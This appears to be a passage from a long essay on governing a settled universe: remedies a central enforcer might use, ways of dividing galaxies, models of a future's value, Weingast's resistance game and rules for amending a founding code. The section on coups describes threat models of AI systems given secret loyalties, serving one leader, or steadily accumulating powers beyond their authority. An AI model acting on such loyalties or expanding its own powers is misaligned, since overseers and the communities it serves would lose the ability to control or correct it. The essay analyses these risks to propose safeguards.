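Defenders of such bargains argue that a state that expects to receive nothing has every reason to race for superintelligence or start a war. They add that religious toleration has worked better than most other settlements that people have tried. These arguments are a strong case for offering every power a share, but a weaker case for offering it unconditionally, since religious toleration didn't require anybody to give a ruler subjects who don't exist yet.

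The best time to attach conditions is probably before settlement begins. A dictator who accepts exit rights and a ban on torture for future colonies gives up no control over the people he rules now, so he might sign. He might also sign because he expects nobody to enforce the conditions. He could lose his share under the treaty if he blocked inspections, but taking it back from an established colony could mean fighting the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

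### How much each remedy enlarges the centre

The table lists the main remedies, roughly from the smallest addition to the centre's powers to the largest.

| Remedy | What the centre must do | Whom it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exit only | Keep borders open and free anyone held against their will | Children, people who can't imagine leaving, and people like Martinez who want to stay |
| Education rules | Approve lessons or send teachers | Adults who are already trapped; minds that never needed schooling |
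| A floor of individual rights | Hear members' complaints and overrule local law on a few subjects | Anyone too frightened or isolated to complain |
| Inspections | Enter communities uninvited and talk to people alone | Anyone whose makers or AI have removed the wish to complain |
| Limits on creating minds | Audit computing and examine how builders design minds | People whom other people have indoctrinated |

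Centrally enforced basic rights add a good deal of protection beyond the right to leave, if the list of rights stays short. It could prohibit killing, torture, slavery and forced marriage, with the centre acting only when somebody complains. The centre would then rule on individual cases without judging a community's whole way of life. It would still need to define those crimes, and it would face pressure to add more.

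The centre could inspect a community without putting cameras in every home by interviewing randomly chosen members in private. If 5 per cent of members were desperate to leave, 60 interviews would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the community had ten thousand members or ten million. Because interviewees would be chosen at random, an interview wouldn't show rulers that someone had asked for help. If only one member in 1,000 was desperate to leave, the centre would need about 3,000 interviews for the same chance, so this method is better at finding widespread oppression than isolated cases, such as one person locked in a cellar. It also relies on people believing that the interviews are private.

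Education rules may give the centre more influence than inspections would, though they look milder. The centre could give Alexander's lessons through an AI teacher that saw every child for an hour a week and that the community couldn't control. The teacher could also report abuse. But whoever trained it would be speaking privately to every child in every community, and could do more than any law to make the communities alike. A more modest version would let several communities supply the teachers and let parents see the lessons, but not what their child said.

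Limits on creating minds are the most intrusive remedy, and the only one in the table that could address cases where makers give people no wish to leave. The centre would have to decide which programs count as people and which ways of shaping a mind are acceptable. A general rule might also cover parents who use genetic selection to have docile children, while a community could get around a rule limited to computers by creating such people biologically.

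## Dividing resources among communities, and what the result is worth

A dictator's permanent share of the universe would matter less if other people could catch up with him later. On Earth they often can, because families waste fortunes, countries overtake one another and inventors make industries worthless. Settling space may end much of this reshuffling of wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that the first periods of settlement will take in essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us. After that, nobody can catch up by finding unclaimed resources. If the centre protects property, a community that starts with 3 per cent of the stars keeps them unless it sells or gives them away, and its values shape roughly 3 per cent of what happens from then on.

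Communities' shares of wealth can still change a lot before everything has an owner. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other spends more and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the thriftier community has 99 per cent of their combined wealth. *Dos Capital* lists what must be true for patient investors to end up owning galaxies this way. Among other things, people must still make sensible investments in a world of minds far more capable than theirs, governments must not redistribute much, and everyone must respect property claims of any size indefinitely.

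### Ways to divide the stars

If nobody agrees on a rule, whoever arrives first will probably keep what they take. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill calls this "seizers keepers" and thinks it reasonably likely. It requires no treaty or shared idea of fairness, but it encourages wasteful races and leaves the stars with the people most willing and able to seize them. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every past society has made serious moral errors, such as keeping slaves, and that we are probably making similar ones. Whoever reached space first could spread their own moral errors across the universe.

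Equal shares for everyone alive on a certain date would be much fairer. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach and about 8 billion people, so each person would get about two and a half. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that many shares would go to people who have no use for them, would squander them, or would do harm with them. The date also matters a great deal, because someone born a day late would depend on her parents' generosity. But without a cut-off, the centre would need something like Yudkowsky's rule that whoever creates a person must provide for them.

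Shares could instead follow existing wealth. *If stars were given out today* calculates the result for the Milky Way alone, assuming it has about 100 billion stars.

| Net worth in dollars | Share of population | Share of wealth | Average stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
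| More than 1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |

An equal division would give each person about 13 stars. Under this division among communities, more than four-fifths of people belong to groups that would average less than that per person. In the poorest group, every six people would share one star. If people divided the whole reachable universe the same way, members of that group would average some three billion stars each, or about 3 per cent of a Milky Way.

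The practical argument for letting shares follow wealth, or plain power, is that people who could win more by fighting won't sign a treaty that gives them less. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose one power has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for the universe's resources, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. By fighting, it would get 48 per cent of the resources on average, and its rival would get 32 per cent. Both would do better with a 60–40 split or a 50–50 split, or even if they kept 49 and 33 per cent and gave the remaining 18 per cent to people with no armies. Power limits which treaties the rivals would accept, but in this example nearly a fifth of the resources could still be divided according to what is fair.

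An auction would give each galaxy to the highest bidder. If buyers bid the equivalent of all the world's wealth, very roughly $500 trillion, the average galaxy would cost about $25,000. The seller could share the proceeds equally, which might suit people who would rather have a house now than a galaxy later. But a high bid may only show that the bidder is rich. A very low price would also be risky for buyers, because a later government could call the sale unfair and cancel it.

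All of these rules could divide everything at once, before anyone knows what they are dividing. In 1494, about fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line to separate their claims to newly found lands. They had hardly any maps of the far side of the Atlantic, and the people who lived there had no say. Brazilians still speak Portuguese partly because of that division. MacAskill recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. People could also release the stars in stages, so that later generations could correct early mistakes. But the winners of the first round could use their new resources to win the second. Somebody would also have to guard the unreleased stars, possibly for thousands of years, which is much the same job that Forethought gives its nightwatchman.

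### AI 2040's plan and the permanent underclass

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) combines several of these rules. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China control AI jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040, after which governments consult superintelligent AIs about settling space. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project kept this material out of the main text because it worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

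In one critic's account of the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them for assets on Earth. Rich people buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before advanced AI determines who permanently owns much of the cosmos. One plan reserves a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers releasing a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. It suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic.

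The reserve would reward good conduct during the dangerous years before the division. But with a prize as large as a galaxy, many people would pretend to be generous in order to win it, and the judges would have to distinguish them from people who really were generous.

The critic's main objection is that the plan accepts a permanent underclass as long as its members are rich by today's standards. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and usable energy limits how long a mind can keep running. Most people would soon tire of extra mansions but might still want more years of life. On this view, someone with one galaxy would live for an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. Expecting a final division when advanced AI arrives could also do harm now, because it gives people a reason to grab whatever they can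 beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays the division.

The critic compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what the state had owned. The analogy fits in one respect, since Russians had little idea what a voucher was worth and nobody knows what a galaxy is worth. But many Russians sold during an economic collapse, when they badly needed the money. In *AI 2040*, each citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so hardly anyone would have to sell a galaxy out of need. They might still sell too cheaply because a distant galaxy is of no use to its owner for millions of years.

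To prevent this, the critic would make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Many countries already treat kidneys this way, and the United States does the same with most pension rights. The rule would keep a large class of people from selling their future, but it would also block trades that benefit both sides, and the centre would have to look for disguised sales. A milder rule could protect a minimum, so that a person with two and a half galaxies could sell one and a half but would have to keep one.

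### Whether trade would undo the first division

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib worry much less about who owns what at the start. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who will pay most for them. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. A democracy can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

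Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, individual, medium-sized holdings, even if the first arrivals simply keep what they seize. They think common ownership leads people to overuse resources and gives them too little reason to develop them. Very small holdings make bargaining expensive. Building something across a thousand tiny plots would take a thousand agreements, and any owner could hold out for a fortune. This is a good argument against dividing a star system into billions of pieces, but a much weaker one against giving each person whole galaxies, because those holdings would be very large.

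Goldstein and Salib's history explains how companies lose their markets better than it explains how rich families lose their wealth. An owner who sells a star gets something of similar value in return, so trade can put the star to better use without making anyone else much richer. Large fortunes on Earth also shrink through taxes, careless heirs and division among many children, but owners who never aged would have no heirs. They might not lose their market to a substitute either, since people could replace whale oil with kerosene but nobody knows of a substitute for energy itself. Reducing these fortunes would therefore depend mostly on redistribution, which Goldstein and Salib support, but a government would need a great deal of power to tax the owner of a thousand galaxies.

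*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence, and attributes the idea of trading OpenAI shares for galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". In the comments, one defender of the idea replies that developers will probably keep telling their AIs to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, because they will have little time to change their methods before superintelligence arrives. If governments then take good advice from such AIs, present-day ownership might survive.

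Both outcomes seem possible. A deed to a galaxy that nobody has reached is a promise, worth something only if whoever controls the probes keeps it. A central enforcer could make the promise reliable, but its builders would first have to choose which old claims it should recognise. They might have little reason to honour shares in a company that no longer mattered.

### Why the best futures may be a small target

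Even if the centre honoured every share, a universe of self-governing communities might be worth much less than it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a "common-sense utopia" could miss most of the achievable value. In the utopia they imagine, a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many groups and cultures. War is over, and hardly any person or animal suffers needlessly. This is very close to a successful Archipelago.

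One way to measure a future's value is to compare it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of each. Common-sense utopia might fall far short of the best feasible future because it is too small, because it treats digital minds as property, or because it bans the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Its inhabitants might never notice, just as few people today think their country is worse for having fewer happy citizens than it could have, though on some theories of population ethics it is.

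A simple model shows how one flaw can spoil an otherwise good future. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A future that scores well on four factors is still worth almost nothing if the fifth is close to 0. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of about 0.034, and one better than 999 out of 1,000 has a value of about 0.48.

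This result depends on multiplying the factors. If a future's value were the sum of its factors, one with four excellent factors and one terrible one would still be very good. So Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider different theories of value. On a linear view, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even if people settled everything, they would have to use most of it in a very particular way to achieve most of the possible value, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than ordinary ones.

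On some bounded views, which put a ceiling on value, one solar system of misery would remove more than half the value of an otherwise nearly perfect universe. This follows if the view counts good and bad things separately, treats them symmetrically, and holds that one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily produce that much good, but one miserable solar system would also get more than halfway to the worst possible amount of bad. This is a problem for any design that lets communities run their own affairs, because among millions of star systems, some communities will probably do something terrible.

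Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that a bounded view can be easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the upper limit on value. They find such views implausible because adding one happy solar system to a universe split evenly between good and bad could take the universe from having no value to being wonderful.

Their argument is convincing if value is linear, but less so for people who doubt that anyone can put numbers on whole futures. A low score also sounds worse than it is. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that nobody would call our own world barren if all the harm and pain were removed, even though it might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

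### A certain tenth or a one-in-ten chance of everything

Suppose ten groups have equal shares of the universe, and only one has the right values. That group gets full value from its resources and the other nine get none, so dividing the universe guarantees a tenth of the possible value. If one group, drawn at random, ruled everything instead, there would be a 10 per cent chance of achieving all the value and a 90 per cent chance of achieving none. The expected value would also be a tenth.

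If value is linear in resources, dividing them among any number of groups is worth as much, on average, as a lottery in which each group's chance of ruling equals its share. If group *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the resources and produces value *vᵢ* from each unit, both are worth *s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …* in expectation. On these assumptions, someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer an archipelago to a dictator chosen by lot.

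By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a future worth a tenth of the best one is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best one, though most people would much rather have the certain tenth. Any caution therefore has to be reflected in how much value resources produce. If value grows with the square root of resources, the right group can produce about 32 per cent of the possible value with its tenth of the universe. The lottery is still worth only 10 per cent on average, so dividing the universe is more than three times as good.

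Not knowing which group is right doesn't change the linear calculation, but it matters if some groups need much less than others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society where most people have ordinary moral views and would be content to turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia. A smaller group of utilitarians wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happiness. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want, and the future is excellent whichever group is right. Fully inalienable shares would prevent this bargain.

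Trade can help only if at least one owner holds the right values. If 1 per cent of people hold those values and five people chosen at random own everything, the chance that any of the five holds them is only about 5 per cent. With 1,000 owners chosen at random, at least one almost certainly does.

Groups with different values may also share some goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* finds that distributing power and letting people coordinate usually increases spending on these goals. Suppose each of ten groups has one unit of resources. A group gains 1 from each unit anyone spends on its private goal, and 0.5 from each unit anyone spends on a goal they all share. Acting alone, each group would spend its unit on its private goal and gain 1. If all ten agree to fund the shared goal, each gains 5. If one group chosen at random controlled all ten units, it would spend them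 on its private goal and gain 10, but each group would have only a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, so its expected gain would be 1. Forethought found exceptions for some plausible kinds of preference. Groups can also agree on a goal that is worthless or cruel.

Separate communities can also learn from one another. If the communities holding half of the other nine-tenths of resources eventually copied the one with the right values, the division would be worth 55 per cent instead of 10. A lone ruler would have no neighbours to learn from. But an appealing bad idea could spread just as easily as a good one. Forethought argues that even superintelligent advisers may not bring people to agree, because people will start from different values, reflect in different ways and sometimes refuse to follow the conclusions they reach.

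When several things must all go right, a single ruler has an advantage over groups that each control one subject, but not over separate communities that each make all the decisions in their own territory. Suppose the future depends on two decisions, and a tenth of groups would get both right while the rest would get both wrong. If a different random group made each decision for the whole universe, both would be right only 1 per cent of the time. If one random group made both, they would be right 10 per cent of the time. If separate communities each made both decisions for themselves, a tenth of the communities would get both right.

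### Where the comparison breaks down

The calculation assumes that mistaken groups produce nothing of value, but some could do much worse. Suppose one group in ten produces 1 unit of value from each unit of resources, another produces horrors worth –5 per unit, and the other eight produce nothing. The division and the lottery are both worth –0.4 on average. If a central enforcer prohibits and prevents the horrors, the division is worth 0.1 instead. The same prohibition doesn't improve the lottery if the ruler isn't bound by it. A short list of prohibitions can therefore greatly increase the division's value, if the centre can enforce it.

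The lottery also overstates the value of dictatorship, because nobody chooses dictators at random. Whoever wins a struggle for absolute power is likely to be more ruthless than average. If only 2 per cent of such people had the right values, the dictatorship's expected value would be 2 per cent of what is possible, compared with 10 per cent for the division. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and pursuing it. If so, dictatorship would be worth more than the division, but this assumes that the dictator would want to discover his own mistakes.

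Trade helps much less when several groups have linear values. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with a different kind of mind have little to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but want to worship different gods. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Some apparent rivals can still share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise.

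MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through the arguments about trade and agreement, he raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent. Both figures are judgements, but they suggest he expects bargaining to secure only a small part of what people could achieve.

Bargaining also exposes people to threats, which a lone ruler would not face. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose their shares to less scrupulous people. The centre could ban such threats, but it would have to distinguish them from hard bargaining, and Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably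 stopped them.

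## How the centre can outgrow its limits, and who may change its rules

All of these bargains rely on a centre that enforces them and takes nothing for itself. To stop a community from building a plague weapon, the centre must be able to enter its territory uninvited, defeat its police and seize its laboratories. A force that can do that can also install a governor or collect whatever taxes it likes. Both require the same sensors, ships and soldiers, so giving the centre only a few rules to enforce does not make it weaker.

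But the centre doesn't have to be stronger than all the communities combined. Suppose there are 1,000 equally strong communities and the centre is as strong as 300 of them. It can stop any one community or small conspiracy, but 400 communities acting together could defeat it. Its limits will hold if enough communities are willing to defend one another, and game theorists have studied when people do that.

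### Weingast's game

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler will respect limits only if he would lose more by breaking them than he would gain. In Weingast's game, a sovereign faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both resist him.

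The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui ran a version of this game in a laboratory. The payoffs below come from their 2012 paper, *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each cell gives the payoff to the ruler, then to A, then to B.

| What the ruler does | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
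| Robs A and pays off B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs a group, it loses 6. He collects 3 and the rest is wasted. If he robs only one of the two groups, A or B, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works.

Suppose they play only once. If the ruler robs A, B gets 9 by doing nothing and at most 8 by resisting, so B stands by. A expects this and submits rather than waste a unit resisting alone. The ruler ends up with 8, more than the 6 he gets by respecting both groups. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. There is a second equilibrium in which the ruler robs B and A stands by, and a third in which he robs both groups and each submits because it expects the other to submit. Respecting both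 groups produces the largest total, 22 units, but it is not an equilibrium.

If they play repeatedly, the ruler may hold back. Suppose A and B both resist whenever the ruler robs either of them, but if one ever stands by, all resistance ends and the ruler robs both from then on. When the ruler robs A, B can stand by and get 9 now and 2 in every later round, or resist and get 7 now and 8 in every later round. By standing by, B gains 2 units once and then loses 6 units a round. B will therefore resist if it values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff now. The ruler knows this and leaves both groups alone.

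But the centre robbing A for ever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If A expects B to stand by, A has no reason to resist, and if A doesn't resist, B has no reason to either. The outcome depends on what the groups expect of each other, so a clear written limit matters. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment, and that the standard has to be clear, stable, open and universal. A rule that the centre must not be "oppressive" would be little use, because B could always tell itself that A's case was different. A rule that the centre may not keep troops in a community for more than 30 days is much better, because anyone can tell when it has been broken and knows that everyone else can too.

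Such a line is harder to draw for a minimal centre than for Weingast's sovereign, because the centre's legitimate work, like its abuses, consists of using force against one community while the others benefit. If the centre closes a laboratory in community A, people in community B may not know whether the laboratory was making a plague or A had only displeased the centre. The centre may refuse to publish its evidence because it includes instructions for making the plague. Inspectors chosen by lot from several communities could examine the evidence in private, which would help if they understood it and their neighbours believed them.

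### What happened in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had 378 students play repeated versions of the game for money, with neutral labels in place of words like "ruler" and "rob". They compared the results with earlier sessions in which players met new partners every round. With new partners and no messages, rulers violated somebody's rights 92.5 per cent of the time in the later rounds. The figure was 67.4 per cent when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, and 44.3 per cent when the two subjects could also exchange private messages about whether they intended to resist.

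Rulers nearly always robbed one subject and paid off the other. They seldom tried to rob both, perhaps because their early attempts met joint resistance 69 per cent of the time. Repeating the game also helped rulers, because they could punish a favoured subject who had sided with the victim. In one set of games, nine favoured subjects resisted alone in the first round, and rulers made eight of them the next victims.

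In another version, the experimenters shuffled the subjects' labels every round, so the ruler couldn't tell which of them had resisted him. Favoured subjects then resisted 30.2 per cent of the time instead of 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. In the versions with messages, the favoured subject's message mattered most. When both subjects promised to resist, they did so together in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, but when the favoured one didn't promise, they did so in at most 4 per cent.

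Students playing for US$25 to US$40 are a weak guide to how nations behave, although *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that small groups making joint decisions resisted about as often as individuals did. The results are still a reason to worry about surveillance, because subjects resisted most when the ruler couldn't read their messages or identify who had opposed him. An enforcer that audits every large computer and watches for plots against itself might well be able to read messages and identify opponents.

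### Too weak to work or too strong to resist

Weingast's groups only need protection from their ruler, but communities also need a centre that does its job. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes two dilemmas that every federation faces, and fixing one tends to worsen the other. The centre may be so strong that it overpowers the members, or so weak that each member leaves the others to contribute and the union falls apart.

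An earlier model by de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, shows when communities need a centre at all. Suppose each community can pay 1 unit a year towards a shared watch for new diseases. Each unit produces *b* units of benefit, which all *n* communities share equally. Everyone gains if everyone pays, but each would rather let the others pay. Without a centre, they can threaten to stop paying for ever as soon as anyone cheats. If *d* is the value they put on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, and *bd* is less than 1, this threat works only in groups no larger than

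*n* = *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*).

If *b* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.6, the largest group that can cooperate has six members. With a seventh member, a community gains by cheating, because it bears a smaller share of the loss when it doesn't contribute. More patient communities can cooperate in larger groups, and if *bd* is at least 1, groups of any size can. Cooperation is harder when others can't easily detect cheating.

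A centre that can catch and fine cheats solves the problem, but somebody then has to decide how much of the gain it may keep. In the model, almost any division can last, whether the members or the centre keep nearly everything. A constitution helps by specifying which division members should insist on. The centre can take more when members would lose more by leaving the union, and it takes more from some members than others.

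This last result is discouraging for a minimal centre, which can't let any community secede because a community outside its authority could build the forbidden weapon. On this model, communities under such a centre would have about the weakest bargaining position possible.

Communities would have some leverage over a centre that depended on them for money, because they could stop paying if it overstepped. But they might also stop paying when it was acting within its limits, as Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe in the United States before 1787, when the national government had no reliable revenue of its own. An AI enforcer might not need taxes once it had its own mines, factories and power supply. To keep their leverage, communities would have to prevent it from becoming self-sufficient, which would be very difficult if it had to police distant stars.

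### Higgs's ratchet

A centre can also grow without anybody plotting to enlarge it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in the twentieth century partly through a *ratchet*. A war or depression makes people demand government action. The government takes new powers, often hiding the cost by giving orders instead of raising taxes, as it does when it conscripts soldiers. When the crisis ends, it gives back some of these powers but not all. New agencies have staff and clients who want them to continue, courts have approved measures they once forbade, and people have become used to the government's larger role. Higgs thought this change in beliefs was especially important because it makes the next expansion easier.

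One of his examples is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a First World War law. President Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in 1933, to close every bank in the United States.

The main criticism is that crises may explain much less than Higgs claimed. Governments in most rich countries grew as their populations became richer and older and as more people gained the vote. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States did. It is hard to show that a crisis caused lasting growth because nobody can observe how large the government would have become without it. Voters may also keep an emergency power because they have found it useful, which might be a sensible decision even though it would look like a ratchet in the records.

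These objections apply more to the size of governments than to the survival of particular emergency powers, which is the greater worry here. Preventing emergencies is a small part of what most governments do, but it is nearly all of a minimal centre's work. An enforcer that must stop 9,999 plots in 10,000 will raise many false alarms, and each gives it a chance to ask for more access. If it doesn't ask and then misses a real plot, the demand for new powers will be overwhelming.

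### When nobody can refuse an order

The people a ruler relies on sometimes refuse his orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. In Forethought's summary, they identify three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to a leader personally rather than to the institution he heads. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

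Each of these dangers would be worse in a central enforcer. A president with a loyal robot army threatens one country, but the head of the centre would already have the authority to send such an army into every community. A programmer who secretly made the nightwatchman loyal to themselves would have an agent on every probe. Some designs also give the centre exclusive access to dangerous AI so that nobody else can misuse it.

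We can use Weingast's game to calculate how much this matters. In the table, joint resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q*, and the ruler knows that both groups will always resist. He gets 12 × (1 − *q*) on average if he robs both groups and 6 if he leaves them alone, so he will hold back only if *q* is more than one half. To deter him from robbing a single group, *q* has to be more than one quarter. If he robs both groups and *q* is less than one sixth, they would do better in that round to submit. An enforcer with a decisive advantage reduces *q* to almost zero, so the threat of joint resistance would not deter it even if the communities were perfectly united.

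Unless the communities have their own weapons, only the way people build and control the enforcer could therefore restrain it. Forethought suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and securing them so that even senior executives have limited access. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and several branches of government could oversee it. These measures seem practical while many people still share control of the hardware, but they would be much harder to introduce once one person's machines guarded the data centres.

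An AI enforcer might also keep to its limits better than people do. Its builders could try to make it indifferent to money, status and its own survival. They could test it in thousands of simulated emergencies to see whether it overstepped, which they can't do with a general. It would have no staff whose jobs depended on an emergency power, so it could give up the power on the agreed day. If the builders succeeded, much of Higgs's ratchet would disappear.

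But a machine whose only aim was to prevent catastrophe could also keep adding to its powers. Every extra camera would make it slightly less likely to miss a plot, so it would always have a reason to add another. Its builders would have to make staying within its authority an aim in itself that it would not give up for a small gain in safety.

A perfectly law-abiding enforcer would have to obey any change in the law. Whoever could change the law would therefore control the most powerful force in the world without needing to stage a coup.

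### A code that nobody can change

One response is to let nobody change the instructions. In the past, founders could not fix a constitution's meaning permanently, because they died and later judges read their words differently. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could change this. Founders could store AI systems that understood exactly what they meant, and later officials could consult those systems in every dispute. They could also keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that differed. If each of three copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance of a majority being corrupted in the same interval would be about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it would be about 0.001 per cent.

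Copying protects a code against accidental change, but it also preserves the founders' mistakes. If the framers of the United States Constitution had had machines to preserve their rules this way in 1787, they could have preserved slavery as reliably as trial by jury.

If a simple majority can amend the code, a faction that wins once can abolish the rules that would let it lose later. So designers need something between a fixed code and one this easy to change.

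### Supermajorities and vetoes

Most constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment. This protects minorities from a temporary majority, and it may also help the constitution last. According to Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, Weingast and Sonia Mittal think a constitution can be stable only if it limits how much people stand to lose, because people who feel that the government threatens their wealth or safety will often support unconstitutional action against it. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) gives a similar defence of rules that restrain majorities, although critics call such rules undemocratic.

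But a supermajority rule also lets a minority protect an error. Under a two-thirds rule, any group with slightly more than a third of the votes can block a correction, and the people who profit from the error are the most likely to form one.

One way to counter this ratchet is to make it easier to take powers away from the centre than to add them. Adding a prohibition might need three-quarters of the communities, while suspending one of the centre's powers might need only two-fifths. But a ban on plague weapons is useless if two-fifths of the communities can suspend the inspections that enforce it, so the most important powers would need the higher threshold for both adding and suspending them. Deciding which powers those are would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

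Giving every community a veto would offer the strongest protection against new powers, but it would make corrections almost impossible. Suppose each of 1,000 communities had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing a badly needed amendment. The amendment would pass about once in 23,000 attempts. If the communities instead formed ten regions, each with one veto and the same 1 per cent chance of using it, the amendment would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

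The United States once had something like a regional veto. Before the Civil War, politicians tried to keep the numbers of slave states and free states equal, which let the South block laws in the Senate. The *American Civil War Project*, a paper on Weingast's website, calls this the "balance rule" and argues that it assured the South that the national government would not harm slavery. Because attacks on slavery could not succeed, most Northerners did not attempt them.

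The veto thus restrained the centre for decades by protecting slave owners from everyone who wanted to free their slaves. It also depended on a balance that settlers kept upsetting. Every time the country expanded, politicians had to extend the rule to new territory. They managed this in 1820 and 1850 but failed in 1860–61, and the war followed. A union settling new stars would have the same difficulty, since each group of colonies could change which side held the veto.

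### Rules that expire

If a law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it past that date, whereas opponents usually need one to repeal it. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, MacAskill argues for putting an expiry date, perhaps 20 years out, on every major new law or institution that advanced AI could make permanent. He finds the idea most compelling where people don't yet know the right answer, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of space.

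Thomas Jefferson went further, telling James Madison that no society could make a perpetual constitution, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every law naturally expired after 19 years. MacAskill's practical example is Intelsat, the satellite organisation, whose members first signed interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

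The same approach could help to found a central enforcer, since communities might accept a voting rule for 20 years that they would never accept permanently. But Intelsat had no army, so its members still had most of their original bargaining power when they renegotiated. A central enforcer could become unbeatable during its first term, and its members would then be unable to force it to renegotiate when the term ended.

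Deadlock is another danger. If the communities failed to agree on a renewal, no one would be left to stop a plague weapon. The code could avoid this by letting newer powers lapse while a small core of prohibitions continued, although that core would then be permanent in practice. Renewal can also become a formality. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

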